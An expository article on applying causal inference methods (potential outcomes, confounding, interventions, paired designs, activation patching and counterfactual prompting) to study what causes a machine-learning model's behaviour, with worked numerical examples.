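# Randomisation, Matching and Ablation as Evidence for What Causes a Machine-Learning Model's Behaviour

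## Causes, effects and confounders in a trained model

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies what an action changes, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure or smaller classes raise exam results. Its methods come from agriculture, medicine and the social sciences, where two things often occur together without either causing the other. Researchers now also use them to study machine-learning models. A large model may have billions of numerical parameters, which training adjusts to fit a set of examples, and nobody writes down a reason for any particular output. When a chatbot refuses a harmless request, the cause might be a phrase in the request, the documents its developers trained it on, or some part of the network's internal calculation.

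A researcher experimenting on a trained model has to establish whether changing the suspected cause changed the output, and whether that change supports the proposed explanation. These two questions are easy to confuse. A researcher can delete a sentence from a prompt, find that the model no longer refuses, and still be wrong about what in the sentence caused the refusal.

### Potential outcomes

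The standard vocabulary for causal effects comes from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who proposed it for randomised experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin, who extended it to studies without randomisation. Holland (1986) summarises it in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. A unit is whatever receives a treatment. In medicine it is usually a patient; in work on models it can be a prompt, a training document, a whole training run or a single forward pass, meaning one run of an input through the network. The treatment is the change whose effect the researcher wants to know, and the outcome is what the researcher measures afterwards. Holland stresses that an effect is always relative to some alternative, the control. For example, the claim "this phrase causes refusals" is incomplete until the researcher specifies what replaces the phrase in the control prompt.

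Each unit has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. The individual effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) illustrates this with a heart patient, Zeus, who receives a transplant and dies within five days but would have lived without it. With death written as 1 and survival as 0, Zeus has Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0, so the effect is 1. Another patient, Hera, survives either way, so the transplant has no effect on her.

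A patient either receives a heart transplant or does not, so only one of the two outcomes can ever be observed. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and describes two ways round it, both of which rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test. A scientist may assume that the unit stays the same from one trial to the next, as most people do when they flick a light switch and conclude that it turned on the light. Or a statistician may estimate the average treatment effect over a population, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E stands for the mean, using some units to estimate the first term and others to estimate the second. A model with fixed parameters is much closer to the light switch than to the patient, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the edit, and this changes what randomisation is needed for.

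An average effect of zero can hide effects on individuals. In the textbook's imaginary family of 20, ten would die if everyone had a transplant and ten would die if nobody did, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant would kill six members who would otherwise have lived and save six who would otherwise have died. The same can happen with an edit to a prompt. If it turns six answers into refusals and six refusals into answers, the refusal rate stays the same, although the edit changed the outcome for twelve prompts.

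### A confounder in a CV screener

Suppose a company uses a model to score job applications between 0 and 1. The model gives every senior applicant 0.8 and every junior applicant 0.4, whether or not they mention volunteering. An auditor who does not know this collects 100 CVs that mention volunteering and 100 that do not. Senior applicants are common in the first group and rare in the second.

| | Mention volunteering | Do not mention it |
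|---|---|---|
| Senior CVs | 80, each scoring 0.8 | 20, each scoring 0.8 |
| Junior CVs | 20, each scoring 0.4 | 80, each scoring 0.4 |
| Mean score | 0.72 | 0.48 |

The mean score is (80 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.4) / 100 = 0.72 for CVs that mention volunteering and (20 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.4) / 100 = 0.48 for those that don't. The gap of 0.24 comes from the different mix of senior and junior CVs in the two groups, though it looks like a reward for volunteering. There is no gap among senior CVs or among junior ones, and adding or removing the volunteering line in any single CV doesn't change its score.

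Seniority here is a confounder, a factor that influences both which units have the treatment and their outcomes. Holland calls the raw gap the prima facie causal effect and shows that, when the treatment has the same effect on every unit, the gap equals that effect plus the difference the two groups would have shown without treatment. For the CVs, the effect is 0 and the pre-existing difference is 0.72 − 0.48, so the whole 0.24 gap comes from which CVs were in each pile.

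The auditor can correct the comparison by standardisation, without editing anything, if the files record seniority. Standardisation takes each group's mean at each level of the confounder and weights it by that level's share of the whole population. Half of the 200 CVs are senior, so both groups have a standardised mean of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. *Causal Inference* gives a medical example with the same structure. In a study of 20 heart patients, 7 of the 13 who received transplants died (54%), compared with 3 of the 7 who did not receive one (43%). But 69% of the transplant group had been in critical condition at the start, compared with 43% of the others. Two-thirds of the critical patients and a quarter of the rest died, whether or not they received a transplant. The standardised risk of death is 50% for both groups.

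Confounding can also hide a real effect. Suppose another screener gives senior applicants 0.6 and junior ones 0.2, and adds 0.24 for volunteering. This time, seniors wrote only 20 of the 100 CVs that mention volunteering, but 80 of the 100 that do not. The volunteers average 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, and the others also average 0.52. An auditor who looked only for a gap between these averages would find none and clear the model. Cho (2024), in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, considers the fact that a lack of correlation does not show a lack of causation more important than the familiar warning that correlation does not show causation.

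An auditor should not hold every recorded variable fixed, because selecting on some variables creates a false association. For example, the original screener could be audited on CVs from a pool of 100 in which seniority and volunteering are unrelated, with 25 CVs in each of the four combinations. If recruiters keep only the CVs that have at least one of the two, the auditor receives 75. Half of the remaining volunteers are senior, so volunteers' scores average 0.6. All of the remaining non-volunteers are senior, so their scores average 0.8. Volunteering now appears to lower an applicant's score by 0.2, even though the model doesn't use it. Statisticians call a variable like "kept by the recruiters" a collider, because two other variables both influence it. Anyone who studies a set of prompts already filtered by how a model responded faces the same problem.

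### Four assumptions behind most estimates

An estimate of an average effect usually leans on four assumptions.

- No unmeasured confounding: once the analyst has accounted for the recorded factors, treated and untreated units would have had the same average outcome under the same treatment. Seniority must be the only thing that separates the two piles of CVs and also matters to the score.
- Positivity: every kind of unit could occur both with and without the treatment. If every senior CV mentioned volunteering, no senior CV would remain to show what happens without it.
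- Consistency: the treatment has a definite enough meaning that each unit has one potential outcome under it, and the units recorded as treated received that version.
- No interference: one unit's treatment does not affect another unit's outcome. A screener that reads CVs one at a time meets this condition, but one that ranks a whole batch in a single prompt may not.

Random assignment secures the first of these on average, and a well-run experiment with a written protocol does much to secure the next two. Without an experiment, positivity is the easiest to check, since an analyst can look for empty cells in a table. Unmeasured confounding is the hardest to rule out because, as *Causal Inference* points out, no number of recorded variables can prove that nothing relevant is missing. The proof would require outcomes that nobody observed.

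Consistency causes a good deal of trouble when one label covers treatments with different effects. NHS England's *Common Assumptions in Causal Inference Methodology* gives the example of a paracetamol study in which some patients take a dose every week and others every day, so "took paracetamol" has no single effect. "Mentions volunteering" is just as loose, since it covers both a three-word entry under hobbies and a page about running a refugee charity. Holland denies that a student's race or gender can be a cause in his sense, since nobody could have exposed the same student to the alternative. Work on a screening model avoids this problem because the model receives only text, which a researcher can change. *Causal Inference* makes a similar point that obesity affects hiring through the employer's perception of it, and the biology behind it may be irrelevant. "The effect of seniority on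 the score" is therefore a usable phrase if it means the effect of particular words on the page.

The University of Oxford's *Causal assumptions* notes that consistency and no interference together are often called the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. The blog post *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (2026) endorses Spiegelman's view that valid causal work can mostly do without SUTVA, because analysts can now model spillovers between units directly and because real outcomes are partly random, whereas the post takes SUTVA to require fixed outcomes. Both objections have some force for language models. A chatbot that picks its words at random can give different answers to the same prompt, and the simplest remedy is to measure the probability of an answer instead of a single answer. Spillovers are harder to deal with, because an analyst who models them must still specify which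 effect is in question, such as the effect of adding a volunteering line to a CV when no other CV in the batch has one.

### Seeing a value and setting it

Potential outcomes define an effect without describing what produces it. For that, researchers use a structural causal model, which lists the variables in a system and gives each one an equation that computes its value from its direct causes, plus any outside noise. The arrows run one way. Changing an input to an equation can change the result, but changing the result does nothing to the inputs. The CV example needs three equations:

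- S, seniority, is 1 or 0 with equal chance.
- V, a mention of volunteering, is 1 with probability 0.8 if S = 1 and with probability 0.2 if S = 0.
- Y, the score, is 0.4 + 0.4 × S.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for acting on such a system. The expression do(V = 1) means replacing the equation for V with V = 1, leaving every other equation alone, and running the model again. Conditioning on V = 1 only selects the cases where V happened to be 1. E[Y | V = 1] is 0.72, since a CV that mentions volunteering probably belongs to a senior applicant. E[Y | do(V = 1)] is 0.6, since adding the line to every CV doesn't change any applicant's seniority. The average treatment effect is E[Y | do(V = 1)] − E[Y | do(V = 0)], which is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the difference with a barometer. A falling needle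 predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. Pushing the needle is an intervention, which is the second of Pearl's three levels of causal question, between observed association and claims about what would have happened in a particular case.

A neural network fits this format unusually well. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁) and Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the internal values, or activations, and Y is the output. The choice of input is the only source of randomness, so a given input and intervention determine everything downstream. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also treats the network's computation graph as the causal graph. Someone who has a network's parameters can read the arrows of this graph off the code, whereas an epidemiologist has to argue for every arrow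 in a diagram of smoking and disease.

Knowing all of a model's equations is a large advantage, but it is easy to overrate. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, observe that a complete mathematical description of a language model would not explain its behaviour in any specific context. They call it a fallacy to treat a restatement of the arithmetic as an explanation. There are billions of equations, and an explanation is usually a coarser claim, such as "this part detects seniority", which still has to be tested empirically.

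Even a correct measurement of an effect can fail to reveal the mechanism. Cho describes a small system in which u feeds two intermediate variables, a = −u and b = u. Ignoring noise, the outcome is their sum, which is zero for any value of u, so u has no total effect. But if a is held fixed, changing u changes the outcome. Both results are correct, but someone who saw only the first would conclude that nothing in the system responds to u.

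### When an intervention changes only its target

Pearl's operator is surgical by definition, while real interventions are often clumsier. The philosopher James Woodward therefore asked what a manipulation must be like before it can show that X causes Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists four conditions on an intervention I:

1. I alone fixes the value of X, cutting X off from its usual causes.
2. I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
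3. I does not itself result from something that affects Y by another route.
4. I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from those on the path from I through X to Y.

The second condition is needed because of placebo effects. Suppose a doctor gives patients a useless drug, and they recover faster because the attention cheers them up. The doctor controlled who took the drug, and the doctor's action caused the faster recovery, but the drug did not.

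Let X be a CV's claim to have volunteered and let I be a researcher's edit that adds it. If the researcher adds the line mostly to impressive CVs, the third condition fails, and choosing the CVs at random would fix this. Random choice does not help with the second condition, because the new line also makes the CV longer and may add words such as "led" and "organised" that would raise the score in any setting. If scores rise after a randomised edit, we can conclude that the edit raised them, but not yet that the claim to have volunteered did.

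The first condition is easy to meet inside a network, because a researcher can overwrite an activation and so replace its equation. Whether the second condition holds depends on how the researcher describes X. If X is "the output of this component", overwriting it directly changes only X, and any change in the score must have come through X. If X is "the network's representation of seniority", the overwritten numbers may also encode the length of the document or the industry, and the score may have changed because of those instead. The same experiment can therefore be a valid test of the component's effect without isolating the effect of seniority.

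### Inside a transformer

Nearly all recent language models are transformers, networks that process text in a fixed sequence of steps. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Millière and Buckner's example, "camembert" might become "cam", "emb" and "ert". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen.

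Each layer contains attention heads, the parts that move information between positions in the text. A head computes three vectors for every token, called the query, key and value. It compares one token's query with the keys of the tokens available to it, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and averages the value vectors using those weights. If the head assigns "Maria" a weight of 0.9 when processing "she", its output at "she" consists mostly of information from "Maria". A layer usually also contains a feed-forward block, made up of units called neurons, which processes each position separately.

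Attention heads and feed-forward blocks add their output to the vector at a position rather than overwriting it. The running total, called the residual stream, carries information from early layers to late ones. This matters for causal experiments because a later component can use the output of any earlier one, and several components can add similar information.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one number for each token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. If "yes" and "no" were the only options, a logit lead of 2 for "yes" would give it a probability of 0.88. The size of an effect depends on whether it is measured in logits or probabilities. An intervention that always adds 1 to the lead has a constant effect in logits, but it raises the probability of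 "yes" from 0.50 to 0.73 when the lead starts at 0 and only from 0.982 to 0.993 when it starts at 4.

### Where a researcher can apply a treatment

In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) divide research on what drives a model's output into three groups, which study features of the input, items in the training data, and components of the network. They argue that the three literatures use many of the same techniques, although they developed largely separately. Researchers can intervene on the input, the training data or the network.

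| Place | Typical unit | Example of a treatment | Example of an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A prompt | Add a volunteering line to a CV | Change in the score |
| Training data | A document or a training run | Leave a set of CVs out of training | Score from the retrained model |
| Internal activations | A forward pass | Replace one head's output with zeros | Log-probability of "yes" |

Editing an input or an activation takes one extra forward pass, whereas testing a training document directly means training the model again without it. Zhang and colleagues describe many of the later methods as approximations to this retraining that need less computation. Editing the prompt can show that the finished model responds to a mention of volunteering, but not which training examples made it do so. The survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) counts intermediate computations, as well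 as inputs, among the causes of a network's behaviour. On that view, a phrase in the prompt and an attention head can both explain the same behaviour, because the phrase may act through the head.

People most often confuse observing a variable with setting it when they study activations. Probing, a common method, trains a separate classifier to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. A probe might predict an applicant's seniority with 95% accuracy from the middle layers of the screener, but this shows only an association between the activations and seniority. Millière and Buckner compare it to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond makes no use of it. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the score changes.

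A reported effect is an average, and the estimand is the exact quantity being estimated, including the populations it averages over. Asiaee proposes that researchers state two populations for every experiment on a network's internals, one of inputs and one of interventions. People tend to forget the second. In one of Asiaee's examples, a test of whether a simplified model matches the original swaps some internal values for those from a different input, each with probability p. At p = 0.1 the test measures whether the simplified model holds up under mild disturbance. At p = 0.5 the disturbance is far more severe, so a simplified model could do well on one test and badly on the other without the results contradicting each other.

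## What random assignment adds when a model can be run twice

Clinical trials rely on random assignment because researchers can observe only one potential outcome for each patient. If a coin toss decides who gets a drug, the treated and untreated patients will be alike on average, so researchers can use one group to estimate what would have happened to the other. Random assignment seems unnecessary for a frozen model, one with fixed parameters, because a researcher can run the same prompt once with the treatment and once without. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes causal inference as filling in the missing entries in a table of potential outcomes, and here no entries would be missing. *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024) uses this to build datasets with both outcomes known, for testing causal-inference methods.

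Scoring each of the 200 CVs with and without the volunteering line would remove the CV screener's false gap of 0.24, because the auditor would compare each CV only with itself. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind, in which researchers generated an impolite version of each polite prompt and a polite version of each impolite one, then sent both versions to GPT-4 Turbo to compare the lengths of the replies.

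The argument assumes that the model behaves identically on both runs, that the researcher can control any randomness in its replies, and that the treatment is the only thing that changes.

### Whether the same prompt gives the same output

A model with fixed weights can give different replies to the same prompt. A chatbot normally draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the system always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same reply. Yet Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a Qwen model gave 80 different replies when it received "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New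 York" and 8 as "New York City".

The cause is that computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers slightly affects the total. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order. A tiny difference is enough to reverse a near-tie between two tokens, and the rest of the reply then follows from a different token. Other users' requests can therefore change the reply, which is a form of interference. When Thinking Machines Lab used routines that keep the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 replies were identical. Such routines are slower, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its own version.

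These differences can be large enough to hide a treatment effect. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. With 32-bit numbers, its accuracy did not vary.

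Suppose a researcher runs all the unedited prompts at night on an idle server and all the edited ones during a busy afternoon. Server load is then a confounder, even though every prompt appears in both groups. Mixing the edited and unedited prompts in random order removes this confounding, as random assignment does in a trial.

The researcher should also run some untreated prompts twice to see how much the output changes without treatment. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, call this an identity control. They ran a small Qwen model over 32,640 token choices, and repeating each input alone changed none of them. Putting the inputs in batches of 32 changed 62, or 0.19%, and in every case the logits of the top two tokens were within 0.05 of each other. Because the identity control showed no changes, they could attribute all 62 to batching. In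 another of their tests, batching disturbed about half of the model's calculations on inputs of 256 tokens and none on inputs of 512. An edit that lengthens a prompt may therefore also change how the model's calculations are rounded.

### Randomness in the reply

At temperatures above 0, a model can give different replies to the same prompt. One way to control for this is to use the same seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, in both runs. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) point out that a shared seed is not enough if the researcher changes a word halfway through a reply and lets the model continue, because the random draws no longer line up with the original tokens. Their method saves the generator's state at every token and reuses it.

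Even when both runs use the same random numbers, the effect on a single run depends on how the sampler turns those numbers into tokens. Suppose a phrase raises the probability of refusal from 0.3 to 0.5, and the system draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each run. One sampler refuses whenever the number is below the probability of refusal, so the phrase turns 20% of runs from answers into refusals and none from refusals into answers. A second sampler refuses below 0.3 without the phrase and above 0.5 with it, so the phrase turns 50% of runs from answers into refusals and 30% from refusals into answers. Both samplers give the same refusal rates and the same average effect of 0.2, so we can't work out from the refusal rates how many individual runs the phrase changed. Chatzi and colleagues resolve this by choosing a sampler that keeps the original token unless the change makes some other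 token relatively more likely, a choice that doesn't alter the average effect.

Sharing the random numbers makes the average difference between two runs easier to estimate. Suppose two identical copies of a model answer every question correctly half the time. One will be right and the other wrong on about half the questions if they draw separately, but never if they share their draws. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, found that sharing draws cut the number of samples needed to compare models by up to 75%. Sharing draws also helps when comparing two versions of a prompt, provided that the shared draws tend to push both outcomes in the same direction.

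Setting the temperature to 0 changes the quantity being measured. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions between 1/3 and 1. Its average score is 2/3. At temperature 0, probabilities above 1/2 become 1 and the rest become 0, so the average rises to 3/4. Miller recommends using the model's probabilities directly where possible, and otherwise averaging several replies to each question.

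### Treatments that bring other changes or cannot be undone

Running a prompt twice does not ensure that only the treatment differs between the runs. *Compared to What?* (2026) notes that changing one attribute in a prompt also changes its vocabulary, syntax and token statistics. Random assignment does not solve this either, since the volunteering line would lengthen the CV even if it were assigned at random.

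Some treatments also prevent a second run. When the treatment is a training choice, the researcher has to train another model to see the other outcome. *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (2022) studies the effects of training settings and notes that retraining a large network for every setting takes too much computation, so the fundamental problem of causal inference applies again. One response is to assign training documents at random. The limit is stricter in experiments on a model's users, because reading one version of a reply cannot be undone. A company that wants to know whether a new style of reply makes users more trusting has to assign users to styles at random, as in a drug trial.

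### Choosing inputs at random

Running a model twice, with and without the treatment, can replace random assignment, which decides which units receive the treatment and makes the groups comparable. It cannot replace random sampling, which decides which units enter the study and lets researchers generalise the result to a wider population.

Suppose mentioning volunteering raises a screening model's score by 0.10 for senior CVs and has no effect for junior ones. An auditor who runs every CV with and without the mention will find an average effect of 0.08 if 80% of the CVs are senior, and 0.02 if 20% are. Both averages are exact and unconfounded, but to estimate the average effect for the company's own applicants, the auditor needs a random sample of them.

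Repeating a run exactly can make an unreliable result look reliable. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two models that answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, with one getting 50 right and the other 52. If the models are deterministic, the second will win by two in every repeat of the test. But the number of correct answers would typically vary by about 5 from one set of 100 questions to another, so a new set could easily reverse the order.

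The same problem affects claims about a network's components. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the measured importance of a connection as a random variable, because it depends on the input and on the altered input used for comparison. They found that redrawing the data often changed which connections a standard method selected as the circuit for a task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that the circuit also depended on the sentence template. When GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, had to match verbs to singular or plural nouns, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no connections in common. If a researcher tests 1,000 random nouns in a single template, the result may hold only for that template.

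Prompts from the same template, or questions about the same passage, provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller analysed a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies from sample to sample, was about three times as large when the calculation accounted for questions sharing a passage.

When the treatment is a training method, researchers also need to sample random seeds. Hermann, Hu and Mozer, in *Experimental Design and Analysis for AI Researchers*, advise using several seeds and giving both training methods the same ones. Using several seeds shows whether the result depends on one lucky start, and matching them prevents one method from getting better starts than the other.

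### Paired and unpaired designs

In a paired design, both arms of the experiment use the same units, as when a researcher matches seeds or runs the same prompts with and without an edit. In an unpaired design, the researcher edits one set of prompts and compares it with a different set.

Suppose the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.3 in each arm and there are 100 prompts per arm. The unpaired standard error is

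√((0.3² + 0.3²) / 100) ≈ 0.042.

If the researcher uses the same 100 prompts in both arms, and the two outcomes for a prompt have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error is

√((0.3² + 0.3² − 2 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3) / 100) ≈ 0.013.

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which is 0.083 for the unpaired design and 0.026 for the paired one. If the estimated effect were 0.05, the unpaired interval would include zero and the paired interval would not. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.05, the researcher would need about 565 prompts per arm without pairing and about 57 with it.

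If the outcomes are deterministic, the average difference for those 100 prompts has no error. The 0.013 describes uncertainty about the prompts the researcher did not draw. That figure is hard to interpret if the researcher wrote the 100 prompts by hand with no wider population in mind.

Hermann and colleagues show how much the choice of test matters, using two models scored on the same five data splits. The models' mean scores are 51 and 41. A test that ignores the pairing gives a p-value of 0.53, so a gap this large would be unremarkable if the models were equally good. A paired test of the same ten scores gives 0.003, because the first model scores higher on every split. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired test to more than two conditions with a repeated-measures analysis of variance.

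Random variation in replies weakens the correlation between paired outcomes, which makes pairing less helpful. Wang calculates that, on a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models would need to differ by 11 percentage points for an unpaired test to detect the difference. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

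### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Asiaee's proposal to state a population of interventions as well as one of inputs belongs to a framework called Certified Interventional Fidelity. Its estimand is

θ = E[Y(X, I)],

where X is an input drawn from a stated distribution, I is an intervention drawn from another, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. The score might record whether a simplified network disagrees with the original after the same intervention, or how much of a behaviour returns when a researcher restores some components.

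If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a confidence interval for θ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average score is within √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) of the true mean. For a half-width of 0.05 at 95% confidence, n must be at least ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²), which rounds up to 738. This number does not depend on the size of the network, although the compute per test does.

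The guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good, because each check is another chance of a false positive. With ten independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Checks on a growing sample reuse earlier data, so the actual figure is lower, but still above 5%.

Asiaee's remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true mean at once with probability at least 95%. The simplest version divides the 5% allowance for error among all possible sample sizes, giving sample size n a share of 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²). These shares add up to 0.05 over all n, so the researcher can stop at any time, but the intervals are wider. After 738 tests the half-width is about 0.11, and it takes 4,172 tests to reach 0.05.

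A second version needs far fewer tests when the scores vary little. The researcher places an imaginary bet against each possible value m of the mean, starting with a stake of 1. Each test multiplies the stake by 1 + λ(Y − m), where the procedure sets λ before seeing the score Y. If m is the true mean, the bet is fair and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the researcher can reject m if it does. Suppose a simplified network never disagrees with the original, so every disagreement score is 0. The largest bet that Asiaee allows against a disagreement rate of 0.1 multiplies the stake by 1.05 each time, so the stake passes 20 after 62 tests. In practice the procedure has to learn how much to bet, and it took 64 tests to establish at least 90% agreement, compared with 889 for the simpler sequence.

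Researchers may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose failures. This biases an ordinary average, but weighting corrects it. Suppose 10% of the stated interventions are of a kind that causes disagreement half the time, and the rest never do. The true disagreement rate is 0.05, but if the researcher draws that kind half the time, the raw average will be about 0.25. Importance weighting multiplies each score by its intervention's intended frequency divided by the frequency actually used. The weight for the kind that causes disagreement is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, which brings the expected average back to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05.

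Asiaee first tested the framework on a network with fewer than 700,000 parameters that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Asiaee simplified the network by removing some of the 512 units in its second hidden layer. Each test took two images and gave each remaining unit a probability p of having its value for the first image replaced by its value for the second. Fidelity is the proportion of tests in which the original and simplified networks still predicted the same digit.

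| How 256 of the 512 units were removed | Fidelity at p = 0.1 | Fidelity at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the units that vary least | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merge units using fitted linear formulas | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Remove units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

All three simplified networks passed a threshold of 0.90 at p = 0.1, but none passed at p = 0.5, so the result depended on how many units each test swapped. At p = 0.1, the best network passed after 64 tests with betting and 1,141 with the simpler sequence. The choice of score also mattered in a separate comparison at p = 0.5, where fidelity was 0.674 when the score counted mismatched predictions and 0.578 when it measured the difference between the networks' predicted probabilities.

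A network with half its units removed at random still passed the 0.90 threshold at p = 0.1, so a certified score is weak evidence that a method has found the units that matter. Asiaee points out more generally that the framework estimates a chosen quantity but cannot show that the proposed explanation captures the network's causal structure.

Directing tests towards likely failures brought little benefit. Ordinary random sampling needed a median of 88 tests to show that a poor simplification fell below 0.70, while a sampler that learned from earlier failures needed 118. The medians for showing that a borderline simplification exceeded 0.90 were 1,217 and 3,800, respectively. These figures come from only five runs per method.

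The second experiment used GPT-2 Small, which has about 124 million parameters. In a typical prompt, Mary and John visit a shop, John hands over a drink, and the text stops just before the recipient's name, which should be "Mary". Asiaee ran the model on altered prompts while restoring selected attention heads to their values from the original prompts, a technique called activation patching. The score was the share of the model's lost preference for the right name that returned, with scores below 0 counted as 0 and those above 1 as 1. Restoring 3 heads gave an average score of 0.964, and restoring 13 gave 0.972. After 2,000 tests, the betting intervals extended about 0.005 either side of these estimates, and the simpler intervals extended about 0.070. The cut-offs can make a circuit look better or worse than it is. If restoring it gave −1 on half the prompts and 1 on the rest, the reported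 average would be 0.5 when the true one was 0.

Both networks are tiny by current standards. The guarantees would hold for a larger model, but the fidelity scores and the savings from betting might not carry over.

### Testing many components

Researchers often test every component and report the one with the largest effect. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads. If none of them affected a behaviour and a researcher tested each at the usual 5% level, about seven would appear to matter by chance.

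The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, giving 0.05 / 144, or about 0.00035, for each head. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a confidence interval with a half-width of 0.05 then requires 1,732 tests per head instead of 738. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers two less strict alternatives. Holm's method also limits the chance of any false positive, but relaxes the threshold as it moves from the strongest result to the weakest. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected proportion of false positives among the reported findings, which suits a first search better than a final claim. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists methods for screening thousands of neurons among the contributions statisticians could still make.

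The researcher can also use one set of prompts to choose the most promising heads and a fresh set to measure their effects. Without the second set, the reported effects will tend to be too large, because the chosen heads probably ranked highest partly by chance.

An effect can remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests and still be too small to matter. Nearly every head in a network may change the output slightly, and with enough prompts a researcher can detect even a trivial change. Hermann and colleagues therefore recommend deciding on the smallest effect of interest before choosing the sample size, and reporting the effect size along with its statistical significance.

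## Changing the prompt and choosing a fair control

The most direct way to test whether a phrase causes a behaviour is to change the phrase and see whether the behaviour stops. Researchers call this counterfactual prompting. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a script that included a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies max by a random fraction, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9.

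An experiment on this mistake has four steps:

1. State the suspected cause. Here it is that the names "max" and "min" suggest the limits of a range.
2. Edit only that. The experiment renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and left the rest of the code alone.
3. Resample. Single replies can differ by chance, so the experiment drew 30 replies to each version of the prompt.
4. Compare the rates. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 replies to the original and 1 of 30 replies to the edited version, a fall of 83 percentage points.

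The fall shows that renaming the parameters changed the behaviour, but not that Gemma wrongly treated the names as the limits of a range. The word "max" might have triggered the error for some other reason. Two further edits helped to rule out other explanations. The error also occurred with the names "upper" and "lower", so it didn't require the word "max". The names "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it, so descriptive names in general weren't the problem.

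### Why the unedited prompt is a poor control

Drug trials use placebos because the attention patients receive can help them even when the drug does nothing. Prompt experiments need a similar control because every edit changes the wording, and many also change the length and tone. These changes often affect a model's output even when the meaning stays the same.

*Compared to What?* demonstrates this with 919 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, excluding those where the patient's gender was medically relevant. Swapping the gender changed the answers of a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters on 14.9% of the questions, and rewording a single sentence changed 14.1%. A difference this small could easily be chance, so the 14.9% is weak evidence of gender bias. For a 70-billion-parameter model the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%. That difference is statistically significant,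 but much less alarming than 7.4% on its own.

Rewording the prompt is a placebo edit, a change that should not matter. Using the reworded prompt as the control changes the estimand from "target edit minus original" to "target edit minus placebo edit". Ideally, the placebo edit would have every side effect of the target edit and lack only the suspected cause.

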